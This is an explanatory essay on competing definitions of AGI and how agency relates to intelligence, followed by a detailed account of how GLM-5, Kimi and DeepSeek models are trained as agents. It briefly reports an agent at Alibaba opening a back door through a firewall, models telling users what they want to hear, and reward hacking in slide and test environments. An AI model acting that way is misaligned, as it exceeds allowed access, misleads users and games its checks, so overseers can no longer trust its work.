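François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, rejects tests of accumulated skill as measures of intelligence. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what its designers built in, how much experience it has had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. The paper calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence", because a developer can produce skill at almost any task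 with enough training data, and the resulting system need not be intelligent. The definition doesn't require autonomy. The early ARC-AGI tests consisted of coloured grid puzzles, which a system could solve in one answer after studying a few examples, although the newest version is interactive.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. The objection is fair, since a retired surgeon who now learns slowly may still have excellent judgement.

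Agüera y Arcas sets the lowest bar, since he holds that the first large language models were already general. He and Peter Norvig defended this view in a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, arguing that the leading models could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many flaws. Agüera y Arcas told Musser this year that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system gains a much broader capacity by mastering it. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn a lot about the world, and people can then ask it for almost anything.

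Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet. He expects such a system to have read far less than people have and to learn much better, which is close to Chollet's position. Neither Bach's objection nor the claim he was answering concerns whether the system can use tools.

### One coding agent under every definition

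Suppose a company gives an agent its whole invoicing program and asks it to add support for a second country's tax rules. The agent works all Monday without help, discovers after an hour that the tests run only with a particular database setting, and finishes by evening. The harness then deletes the session record, and the model's weights haven't changed. On Tuesday the agent is given a third country's rules and spends an hour discovering the same database setting. Suppose also that the agent's model answers written questions on most subjects about as well as an educated adult.

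| Definition | What decides the verdict | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, universal intelligence | Expected reward across all computable environments | A number that nobody can compute, with no threshold for AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomy, and better results than people in most paid work | Not AGI on programming alone; undecided if it can do most other jobs |
| Morris and colleagues, *Levels of AGI* | Performance across a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills | At least "emerging"; "competent" depends on whether a skill has to last |
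| Chollet, skill acquisition | How efficiently it gains new skills | Undecided, since a finished task shows only skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities, all of which it must have | Not AGI; at most 90% without long-term memory storage |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks | AGI, even before anyone gave it tools |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Autonomy and sustained self-improvement | Level 1 of 4 |

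The agent is identical in every row, but its memory loss disqualifies it under some definitions and barely matters under others. In Legg and Hutter's framework, forgetting lowers the agent's score but doesn't disqualify it. They describe an environment that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. A program that ignores its previous action can't exploit this pattern, but one that remembers a little more can. An agent that loses its memory each evening has the same handicap in any environment where today's reward depends on what happened yesterday.

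This system would not even count as an agent under one recent definition. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires persistent memory in addition to the temporary working state of a task, and excludes a stateless language model because it doesn't pursue goals across interactions. The coding agent has only the temporary state, yet it does a day of skilled work. This suggests that the definition describes something closer to an employee than to the systems developers currently call agents.

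Suppose the company changes the harness so that the agent can write notes to a file and read them on Tuesday morning. The agent now avoids the hour of rediscovery, although its weights have not changed. Burnell and colleagues would count this as better memory, because they recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is awkward, since it resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing against treating language-model agents as normal agents, holds that such systems remain fundamentally stateless whatever external memory people attach. The notes work for the company if they save the hour, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model can learn would consider them a workaround, and a poor one when the lesson is a skill that is hard to write down.

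Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports a similar result for the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under one family of definitions, based on performance, and failed under the families represented by *Levels of AGI*, Hendrycks and Chollet. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so the exact verdicts are only one person's judgement, but his argument that the leading definitions describe different quantities is still persuasive.

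People can have reasons for choosing different definitions of AGI. An investor has reason to care about paid work, and a psychologist about memory. But someone who says that agents have brought AGI closer should name the ability they mean, because "AGI" alone doesn't identify it.

### Whether acting makes a system more capable

Even if the definition of AGI doesn't require agency, developers might be unable to build AGI without it. The best-known argument for this was a response to a proposal about AI safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person. He called this "tool AI". Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, replied in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents in two ways.

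The economic argument is that companies that let the AI act will outcompete those that don't, because a person who has to approve and carry out every action is slow and expensive. Developers' behaviour since then fits this prediction. The argument explains why people build agents, but not why an agent would be more intelligent.

Gwern also argues that learning to act can make a system more intelligent. Thinking and learning involve choices, such as which data to study, how long to work on a problem, when to search a database and which experiment to run next. The methods that train a system to act well in the world can also train it to make these choices well. A system that makes them should learn and reason better than one that only processes what people give it. As a small example, the agent opened the table of month lengths, which the chat model never received.

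This argument is strong for gathering information and weaker for the broader conclusion. A system can choose which page to read or how long to reason without permission to send an email or change a file. Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to improve a system's internal choices and then deploy it only to answer questions. So the argument supports giving AI control over its own inquiries, and a careful developer could stop there if competition allowed it, which is the issue in the economic argument.

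In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, whose phrase Moonshot adopted, argue that training by imitation can't take a system beyond what people already know, so it must learn from its own interactions. They want this experience to come in streams that last for years, with rewards from the environment, such as a heart rate or an exam result, rather than from a person's opinion of a proposed action. By this standard, the forgetful coding agent has a serious defect because each of its streams lasts only a day.

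Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs. It began with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. They also argue from history that a system trained only on the thought of a few centuries ago would explain physics in Newton's terms, and that moving beyond those terms took experiments.

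AlphaProof shows that a system can use experience to surpass its human examples in a field where a program checks every attempt instantly and without error. A drug trial takes years and its result can be misleading, so the same method may be far slower in medicine. The historical argument is right that physics needed somebody to do experiments, but a student can learn modern physics from the published results without repeating them. A learner may need data about what happens when someone intervenes in the world, but it doesn't follow that the learner has to intervene itself. Sensor readings and telescope images also provide information beyond human text, and people can collect them without an autonomous AI.

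The idea that intelligence requires the ability to act is much older than language models. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks claimed in 1986 that intelligent behaviour develops from interaction with an environment. Brooks favoured reactive machines with no internal model of the world. The compendium notes that such machines cope only with situations their designers foresaw.

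More recent theory connects interaction with having a world model, a way to predict what one's actions will lead to. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) cites work by Richens and others showing that, under formal assumptions about goals and environments, an agent able to achieve a sufficiently general range of goals must have implicitly learned a world model. If so, developers who train a system to succeed at a broad range of tasks will also give it a world model. The result leaves open whether a system could acquire an equally good world model from observation alone, without ever pursuing a goal.

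### General intelligence without an agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or developing another service. The collection as a whole could do anything people need, including improving AI, but no single system in it would have broad goals of its own. General intelligence would then be a property of the whole collection, much as a city can do things that no single person in it knows how to do.

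The obvious objection is that somebody has to combine the services. A company that wants a new product needs a plan that connects design, testing and sales, and a service that makes and carries out such plans is effectively an agent. Drexler can answer that a planning service may have a budget, a deadline and human reviewers, and that it can stop when the plan is finished. The evidence since 2019 is mixed. A few general models now do work that he might have expected of many specialised ones, which counts against his view, but people mostly use those models for bounded tasks. A coding agent that finishes a task and keeps no memory of it is quite close to one of Drexler's services, even though its developer trained it to act.

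Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a more radical separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would estimate their uncertainty. In the invoicing example, the system would assign a probability to each possible cause of the failed test, and a person would decide what to change. The researchers want to use it to speed up science and to judge whether another AI's proposed action is too dangerous.

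A sceptic could point out that the ordinary agent loop would turn this system into an agent. At each step the program would query the model for the command most likely to make the test pass and then run it, although nobody had trained the model to act. A Scientist AI's owners could therefore still misuse it. The sceptic also concedes that intelligence doesn't require the ability to act, because the system would already have had the knowledge and reasoning before anyone added the loop.

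Gwern's argument about learning is a more serious challenge. A scientist who never chooses an experiment will probably make slower progress than one who does. The Scientist AI could recommend experiments for people to carry out, which would keep a person in control but slow the research. How much slower it would be has to be tested, and the 2025 paper offered only a research plan, with no finished system to compare with leading agents.

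Removing agency may also take more than leaving out tools. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, which Bengio founded, describes "implicit agency", the tendency of language models to act as though they have goals of their own. One example it gives is an agent at Alibaba that connected to an outside address, in effect opening a back door in the company's firewall. LawZero considers implicit agency a root cause of many problems with current models, including their habit of telling users what they want to hear. If that is right, a model trained on human text may not be a neutral predictor, and a developer who wants a system without goals would have to train for that.

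Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, suspect that the discussion relies too heavily on humans as the model, and that researchers may be overlooking other forms of intelligence. Humans have both intelligence and agency, but that doesn't show that intelligence requires agency.

### Whether AGI needs goals of its own

Every agent discussed so far gets its goal from someone else. *Critique of Agent Model*, a paper from June 2026, treats this as a fundamental limitation. It calls a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows and tools that engineers have arranged around it, and "agentive" if its capabilities arise from its own internal organisation. The paper examines goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, and argues that true agency requires all five to come from within the system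 rather than from a harness. By this standard the coding agent is agentic rather than agentive, since it takes its goal from the company and its stopping rules from the harness.

The paper also proposes an agentive system that would break large goals into smaller ones, maintain an identity that changes over time, and test plans in a separately trained world model. Downes (2026), a writer on learning technology, quotes the paper's call for "continuous and endogenous" learning, in which the agent updates its own parameters from what happens in use and from situations it has simulated. People would continue to oversee the system.

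The distinction identifies real gaps in current agents, including the lack of continuous learning that Hendrycks and colleagues measured. But it has a weakness as a definition of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues deliberately consider what a system can accomplish and ignore how it does so. If two systems can handle the same range of new situations, and one keeps its plans in a file while the other keeps them in its weights, it's hard to see why only one of them should qualify. The best argument for the distinction is probably that engineers can arrange workflows only for situations they anticipate, so a system that depends on those workflows should fail in the open world. But that is a prediction about performance, and a sufficiently varied test could check it without examining how the system works.

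"Goals of its own" can also mean several things. Any agent that works for a day has to create subgoals, as the coding agent did when it tried to find out why the tests would not run. Legg and Hutter don't require an agent to create any other goals, since in their framework the environment sets the final goal through reward. Human employees also take most of their goals at work from an employer, and people don't consider that a sign of limited intelligence.

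Choosing which problems deserve attention is a more demanding ability, and there is a better case for including it in general intelligence. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, observe that the most creative results from language models and agents have so far depended on careful prompts from people. They quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who thought formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. If AGI means matching everything human minds can do, a system that waits for others to pose every question falls short. OpenAI's planned automated researcher, which is supposed to set its own research questions by 2028, would need this ability even if people approve each question.

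Self-chosen goals may also help a system learn. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* proposes that the main function of curiosity and similar drives is to build a world model that prepares an agent for tasks it hasn't met yet. A child who stacks blocks for no reward learns something about balance that will be useful later. Sarkar (2026), in *The Tao of Agency*, calls agents that generate their own goals "autotelic" and notes that most AI systems rest on the opposite assumption, that a designer specifies the goals. If an engineer installs curiosity as a training objective, the agent's goals still come from outside in one sense, but so do people's, since their curiosity and hunger come from evolution. The agent needs to explore without being told where to look if it is to learn this way, and a developer can provide for that without giving it any lasting purpose.

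None of the definitions in the table requires a system to have a lasting purpose that no person assigned. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats agency as independent of intelligence and divides it into rigid preferences, independent operation and persistence toward a goal. A developer could strengthen independent operation, which OpenAI's charter calls for, while keeping preferences flexible enough for the user to redirect the work. Customers who want an agent to ask before it changes their records would presumably prefer that combination.

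## How models are trained to act, according to technical reports

Developers train today's agents in several stages to carry out goals that people give them. The fullest public accounts of this training are the technical reports that accompany open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *GLM-5*, a report from February 2026, covers the whole process from raw text to finished agent. The model it describes has 744 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for any one token.

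| Stage | What the model works on | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | About 27 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers | Predicting the next token |
| Mid-training | About 1.5 trillion tokens, including long documents, software projects and agent trajectories | Predicting the next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of chat, reasoning and agents at work | Imitating the example |
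| Reasoning RL | Problems in mathematics, science and code | A correct final answer |
| Agentic RL | Software, terminal and search tasks | A result that passes a check |
| General RL | Everyday requests | Correct, helpful and well-written replies |
| Distillation | Tasks from the earlier RL stages | Agreement with earlier versions of the model |

### Mid-training on long records

An agent needs a large context window because its record grows with every command. GLM-5 began with a window of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, which a single source file can fill. During mid-training, the team extended the window in three steps, training on 1 trillion tokens with a 32,000-token window, 500 billion with a 128,000-token window and 50 billion with a 200,000-token window. Together, these steps used just over 5% of the model's training tokens.

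As the context window grew, the team increased the share of long documents and synthetic agent trajectories (those generated by software, usually another model). The team also used the history of real software projects, combining a project's files, a reported problem and the change proposed in response into one long text. It collected about 10 million pairs of problems and changes, which came to about 160 billion tokens after filtering.

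These histories show what programmers changed but leave out most of the steps that led to the change. A public record of the invoicing repair would include the complaint and the corrected table of month lengths, but probably not the failed test run or the file the programmer opened before finding the table. Agent trajectories contain those steps. The model is still only predicting text at this point, and nothing in its training depends on whether a task succeeded. It learns what agents' work looks like, much as it learned in pre-training what complaints about broken programs look like.

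Developers differ on how early they add agent trajectories to training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes adding them as soon as the team began to extend the context window, rather than keeping them for post-training. (The institute's models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.) *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on its next model, lists long texts, long videos and long chains of reasoning as mid-training data, but no agent trajectories. Both teams produced capable agents, so an early start may help without being necessary.

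Developers also differ on the use of synthetic text in general. The GLM-5 team filtered AI-generated material out of its mathematics and science pre-training data, whereas the K2-Horizon team used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pre-training. Developers have less choice with agent trajectories, because people have rarely written down every command they typed and every result they saw.

### Imitation with the mistakes masked

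In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good behaviour. To get examples of agents at work, the GLM-5 team built many environments and collected trajectories from them. It improved the collection with specialist models it had trained by reinforcement learning. It also used rejection sampling, which means generating several attempts and keeping the good ones.

Even a successful attempt usually contains mistakes. An agent repairing the invoicing program might first add a day to every due date, see other tests fail, undo the change and then find the faulty table. Discarding this trajectory would waste a useful example of recovering from an error, but a model trained to imitate all of it would also learn to make the error.

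The team kept such mistaken segments in the text and masked them from the loss, the number that training tries to lower. In ordinary imitation, the loss for an example is

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the token at position t, π is the probability that the model gives it, and the sum runs over the tokens the model should learn to write. Masking removes the mistaken tokens from this sum. They stay in the text that the model reads when it predicts later tokens, including the ones that undo the mistake. So the model learns what to do after a wrong edit without becoming more likely to make one.

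This depends on correctly identifying the mistakes, which can be hard. An agent that opens an irrelevant file may have wasted a step or ruled out a plausible cause. Mistakes in slides are easier to identify because a program can often detect a defective page. When the GLM-5 team trained the model to make presentations, the team automatically masked the defective pages and kept the rest of the trajectory.

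The examples also taught GLM-5 to reason before each tool call and, in coding tasks, to keep its earlier reasoning in the record instead of working everything out again. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, made a similar change. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company's previous model lost its accumulated reasoning and had to reconstruct its understanding of the problem whenever the user sent a new message. The new model keeps this reasoning in conversations that involve tools. DeepSeek warns that the model may not get this benefit in some harnesses because they present tool results as user messages. The harness therefore has to match the format the model learned.

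### Learning from a group of attempts

After imitation, the GLM-5 team used reinforcement learning. The team started with problems in mathematics, science and code, including some that require tools, and used programs or judge models to mark each answer right or wrong.

A mark of 1 for a right answer is hard to interpret by itself, because an easy problem earns it almost every time. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method on which the team based this stage, compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt i gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

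Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts in the group. Training then makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task, and two succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, because a rare success is stronger evidence that the model did something unusual and worth repeating.

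If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92), so most of the computation would be wasted. At a success rate of 25%, only about 10% of groups fail completely. Larger groups help with hard problems. GLM-5's reasoning stage used groups of 32, which reduces the 92% to about 72% but takes roughly four times as much computation.

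Developers therefore filter tasks by difficulty. For mathematics and science, the GLM-5 team kept problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could solve. A problem that no model can solve may be too hard to learn from, or its official answer may be wrong.

For agentic tasks, the team gives a simpler formula that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example above, successes would get +0.75 and failures −0.25. The direction of learning stays the same, but the weighting between tasks changes. Removing the division reduces the total weight of a task with one success in eight attempts from about two-thirds to less than half that of one with four successes, so hard tasks contribute relatively less.

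Both versions need a limit on how far the model changes at once. The reasoning stage compares each token's probability under the new and old weights, and stops rewarding further change when the ratio of new to old leaves the range 0.8 to 1.28. This kind of training is also fragile in other ways. GLM-5 has a component that selects which earlier tokens to attend to. When the team used a fast version of this component that could make slightly different selections on identical input, performance fell sharply after a few training steps. A slower version that always made the same selections solved the problem.

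### What an environment contains

Training a model on a mathematics problem requires only a question and a way to mark the answer, but training an agent also requires an environment in which it can act. The environment has four parts: a task, tools, a starting state and a checker that scores the result. In the invoicing example, the task is to correct the due dates, the tools are a command line and a file editor, and the starting state is a copy of the program with the faulty table. The checker runs the tests when the agent has finished.

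Each attempt has to start from the same state for the comparison within the group to be fair. If one agent could see another's corrected table, its success would not show whether it could correct the table itself. Developers usually run each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer's software that they can discard afterwards.

The GLM-5 team's software environments use two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail before the repair and must pass after it. Tests in the second group already pass and must continue to pass, which catches repairs that break something else. The chat model's quick fix for the invoicing program, which added a day to every due date, would pass the first group but fail any test for an invoice in June, so it would earn no reward. If the program had only the first group of tests, the same bad repair would earn the full reward. The agent learns to pass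 the tests, which can cover much less than what the programmer wanted.

### Making environments in bulk

Writing ten thousand such environments by hand would be too expensive, so developers automate most of the work. To build software environments, the GLM-5 team started with real problems and the changes that had resolved them. After filtering out poor descriptions, it used an automated system to work out how to install each project, build a working copy and find the commands that run its tests. A language model then wrote the code that reads the test results. This produced over 10,000 environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages.

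The advantage of these tasks is that somebody needed the repair and a solution is known. But they only cover work that leaves a public record and comes with tests, which excludes much of what programmers do, such as deciding whether a feature is worth building.

Command-line tasks can be built from less starting material. The team collected some real examples, had language models draft many more, and used one agent to turn the drafts into complete environments with instructions, software and test scripts. Another agent checked and improved the environments, looking for tests that didn't match the instructions and for shortcuts that would let a model pass without doing the work. The system produced thousands of environments, and more than 90% could be built successfully.

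In a related system, an agent reads a web page about code, designs a task based on it, and runs an official validation program on its own work. If the validation fails, the agent revises the task and tries again. This method requires few resources and can draw on an enormous supply of web pages, but the validation only checks that a task works as specified, not that anyone would want it done. An agent may also tend to invent the kinds of tasks it already understands.

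Search tasks need questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The team took more than two million web pages that an early search agent had visited and extracted people, places and other entities, and the relations between these entities. It then chose fairly obscure entities, followed several relations outward and turned the resulting network into a question. To answer, an agent has to find each connection on the web.

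The team removed any of these questions that a model without tools answered correctly even once in eight attempts, since the model had probably remembered or guessed the answer. It also removed those that an early agent could solve in a few steps. Finally, another agent checked the official answer and rival answers against the evidence, and rejected questions with more than one correct answer.

Moonshot relied more on synthetic data for Kimi K2. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reading notes, summarises the process as generating descriptions of tools, then agents and tasks for them, then simulated trajectories. A language model judged the attempts against a rubric, or list of criteria. A rubric for booking a trip, for example, might require the agent to check the traveller's calendar before paying for a flight.

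In a simulated environment, a model can generate the output of a flight-booking service that doesn't exist. This is fast and allows many kinds of tools, but the simulator may make mistakes, such as accepting a date that a real service would reject, and the agent will then learn the wrong behavior. Moonshot's Kimi team combined the simulator with real sandboxes that execute code, which provide a more reliable check where one is possible. The team then continued with reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments.

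Some results have no single test for correctness. The GLM-5 team trained the model to make slides using a program that checked each slide's code, the sizes and positions of elements on the finished page, and visual features such as odd areas of empty space. The share of pages with the correct 16:9 shape rose from 40% to 92%. People who compared the slides with those of GLM-4.5, an older model, preferred the new ones 67.5% of the time. The improvement was much clearer in what the program measured than in what people saw, although the two figures aren't directly comparable. The team also had to fix the program when the model learned to score well without making better slides, a problem known as reward hacking.

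Running this takes a lot of ordinary computing in addition to the specialised chips that run the model. DeepSeek reports that one of its clusters manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. These range from containers that start almost instantly to run a single function to full virtual machines that can run any operating system.

### Which step earned the reward

In the agentic stage, a trajectory may contain hundreds of commands and end with a single reward, so the team doesn't know which commands mattered. This credit assignment problem is much worse for agents than for chat models, which are scored on a single reply.

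The group-relative method assigns credit crudely, giving every token the model wrote in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent wastes forty commands and then finds the faulty table, the wasted commands become more likely along with the useful one. If it finds the table immediately but then makes a typo in the edit, training discourages the good search as well as the typo.

The method can still work because such errors partly cancel out over many attempts. Opening the table of month lengths will occur more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the model becomes more likely to do it. Wasted commands occur in both, so their probability rises less. But this requires many attempts, and as tasks get longer, each reward covers more decisions. A project that takes an agent several days and succeeds or fails as a whole would provide very little information for the time and computation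 it takes.

The model also shouldn't get credit for text it didn't write. A trajectory mixes the agent's commands with the output of programs, and training on that output would teach the model to predict test results instead of choosing better actions. The GLM-5 team therefore excludes this output from the training calculation, although the model still reads it. The team also records the exact tokens the model produces. The same text can often be divided into tokens in more than one way, so training software that reconstructs the tokens from the text may reward ones the model never chose.

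### Slow attempts and outdated data

Agents finish at very different times. In a group of eight, seven might take ten minutes and the last one two hours. The simplest form of reinforcement learning waits for all of them before it updates the weights, so the expensive chips that ran the other seven sit idle.

The GLM-5 team trained its model asynchronously. One set of chips continually generates trajectories, while another uses them to update the model. The first set sends trajectories in a batch whenever enough have accumulated, and receives the new weights after a fixed number of updates. A central program runs more than a thousand attempts at once and adjusts the mixture of tasks, so a slow software repair doesn't hold up a quick search.

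Updating the model while attempts are still running keeps the hardware busy but produces outdated data. The weights can change several times during one long attempt, so an agent may start with one version of the model and finish with another. By the time the attempt is used for training, it may contain commands that the current version might never have chosen. Rewarding those commands could push the model in a direction that no longer makes sense.

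To correct for this, the team saves the probability of each token when the agent writes it. During training, it calculates the ratio

rₜ = π_current(aₜ | sₜ) / π_rollout(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the token, sₜ is the text before it, and "rollout" refers to the model that generated the attempt. If the agent chose a token with probability 0.20 and the current model gives it 0.22, the ratio is 1.1, and the token counts slightly more than usual. If the current model gives it only 0.02, the ratio is 0.1. The team ignores tokens whose ratio is too far from 1 in either direction. A standard calculation would need the exact earlier version of the model for comparison, but storing every version would be impractical, so the team accepts some inaccuracy.

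It also discards whole attempts that are too old. Suppose the limit is four versions, an attempt began under version 12, and the current model is version 17. The attempt is five versions out of date, so the team drops it even if the agent succeeded. This is a reasonable way to keep training stable, but the longest attempts are the most likely to exceed the limit. Unless the limit is high, the team may lose some of the long tasks most needed for training.

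Moonshot reached a similar solution for Kimi K2.5. It ignores tokens whose probability changed too much between generation and training, and describes this as essential for stable training on long tasks with tools. Two teams with different models arrived at nearly the same rule, which suggests that outdated data is a general problem.

DeepSeek found that restarting interrupted attempts from the beginning would fill the training data with too many short ones. Its chips can switch to more urgent work at any time, and hardware sometimes fails, so a short attempt is more likely to finish before the next interruption. The model would then learn to write less, whether or not that helped. To avoid this, DeepSeek saves every token as the model produces it, so an attempt can continue from where it stopped. It also records each command and its result, because running a command twice might, for example,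 add the same entry to a database twice.

Sandboxes can also crash, which would make a good attempt look like a failure. The GLM-5 team records why each attempt failed and removes those where the environment crashed. If more than half of the group remains, the team repeats valid attempts to replace the removed ones; otherwise it drops the whole group. With two crashes in eight attempts, for instance, it would repeat two of the remaining six.

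### Training a model to direct other agents

Long tasks are slow partly because an agent normally takes one step after another. Kimi K2.5 can divide a task among several agents that work at the same time. A main agent, the orchestrator, decides whether to create sub-agents, what each should do and how to combine their results. If a user wants the opening hours of two hundred museums, the orchestrator could give twenty to each of ten sub-agents.

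This makes credit assignment harder still. If the final list is wrong, the orchestrator may have divided the work badly, or one sub-agent may have misread a web page. The Kimi team notes that a correct answer doesn't prove every sub-agent did well either. It trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports like the output of any other tool. The reward then changes only how the orchestrator delegates. The drawback is that the sub-agents don't improve from their work.

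The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The main part of the reward, r_perf, measures how well the agents completed the task. The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so the team added r_parallel, a reward for creating sub-agents. An orchestrator could collect that reward by creating pointless sub-agents, so r_finish rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. The team gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on these two added rewards, to zero, so that only the result of the task counted by the end of training.

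It also limits how long a task may take, measured in "critical steps". The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 in total. Adding a fourth sub-agent would save no time unless it took over part of the 30-step job. The limit therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly.

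On WideSearch, a test that asks agents to collect many facts from the web, K2.5's score rose from about 73% as a single agent to 79% with sub-agents. The score combines the share of correct items that an agent found with the share of its returned items that were correct. Moonshot also reports that the work finished up to 4.5 times faster. This is good evidence that delegation helps with broad searches, where the parts barely depend on one another. Delegation suits software repair less well, because each command often depends on the result of the last. Critical steps leave out much of the sub-agents' work, so the faster system may use more computation overall.

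### Combining the skills in one model

After the agentic stage, GLM-5 goes through general RL, which covers writing, conversation, translation and other everyday uses. The team tries to reduce factual and logical errors, make replies more considerate, and improve quality on particular tasks. Scores come from fixed rules, trained reward models, and language models that write out an evaluation. The team combines the three because rules are precise but narrow, trained reward models are easy to exploit, and written evaluations vary too much from one attempt to the next. It also includes replies by human experts because it found that models trained only on model-written text become wordy and formulaic.

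Each stage can damage what the model learned earlier. A model that spends weeks on software repairs may get worse at mathematics, since training changes the same weights and nothing in a repair task rewards keeping the old skill. GLM-5's final stage, on-policy cross-stage distillation, is meant to restore such losses. The finished versions of the model from earlier stages act as teachers. The current model, the student, attempts tasks from a teacher's own training, and each token gets the advantage

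Aₜ = log(π_teacher / π_student).

If the teacher gives a token probability 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is about −1.39, and the token becomes less likely. Because every token gets its own score, the method largely avoids the credit assignment problem and needs only one attempt per task instead of a group. But it requires a teacher that already has the skill, so it can recover an ability or transfer it to another model but is unlikely to make the student much better than its teachers.

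DeepSeek uses distillation for more of its training. For DeepSeek-V4, it trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and following instructions, first by imitation and then with GRPO. A single student then learned from more than ten of these specialists. This step replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for its previous model. DeepSeek also compares the student's and teachers' probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only the token that the student wrote. It says that comparing only the written token, as GLM-5's formula does, gives noisy results and often makes training unstable. The GLM-5 team doesn't report these problems, perhaps because its teachers are earlier versions of the same model and so already resemble the student.

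The K2-Horizon team trained five specialists for its largest model and combined them by merging their weights directly. The merge took a few minutes and, according to the team, kept most of each specialist's gains. DeepSeek says that merging weights often makes a model worse. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because K2-Horizon needed more training after the merge, including examples that taught it to use unfamiliar harnesses. That final round of imitation, with its own learning-rate decay, took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for reinforcement learning. So even for a model built for agentic tasks, developers may spend more time on imitation than on learning from rewards.

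### What the reports leave uncertain

Developers chose which experiments to include in these reports and ran many of the comparisons themselves. Their descriptions of methods are more reliable than their claims about performance, because other engineers can try the methods and a false description would be embarrassing. But even an accurate report can omit the failed attempts that would show how hard a result was to get.

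It's also difficult to tell which changes made a new model a better agent. GLM-5 solved 56.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on the command line, compared with 41.0% for GLM-4.7. Between the two, the team changed the architecture, added training data, built new environments and redesigned its reinforcement learning, and any of these could have produced much of the gain. The team did isolate some parts of the architecture, such as alternative ways of handling long texts, by comparing models that were otherwise alike. To test agentic reinforcement learning the same way, it would have to train the whole model again without it, which would be very expensive.

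The GLM-5 report compares the same model weights under different harness settings. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the model scored 55.3% when its context included the full results of all earlier tool calls. When the harness hid all but the five most recent results, the score rose to 62.0%. A more elaborate version that also periodically cleared the record reached 75.9%. The whole improvement of more than 20 percentage points therefore came from the harness, not from training.

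Open-weight developers also differ in what they disclose. The K2-Horizon team released its training code, its pre-training data and the programs that generated its later data, which it said are the rarest part of open releases. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026), which accompanies a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, highlights reinforcement learning in post-training. According to outside research notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot open-sourced the sandbox software it used for the model's agentic RL. An engineer could run a very large number of environments with this software but would still need tasks and checkers to put in them.

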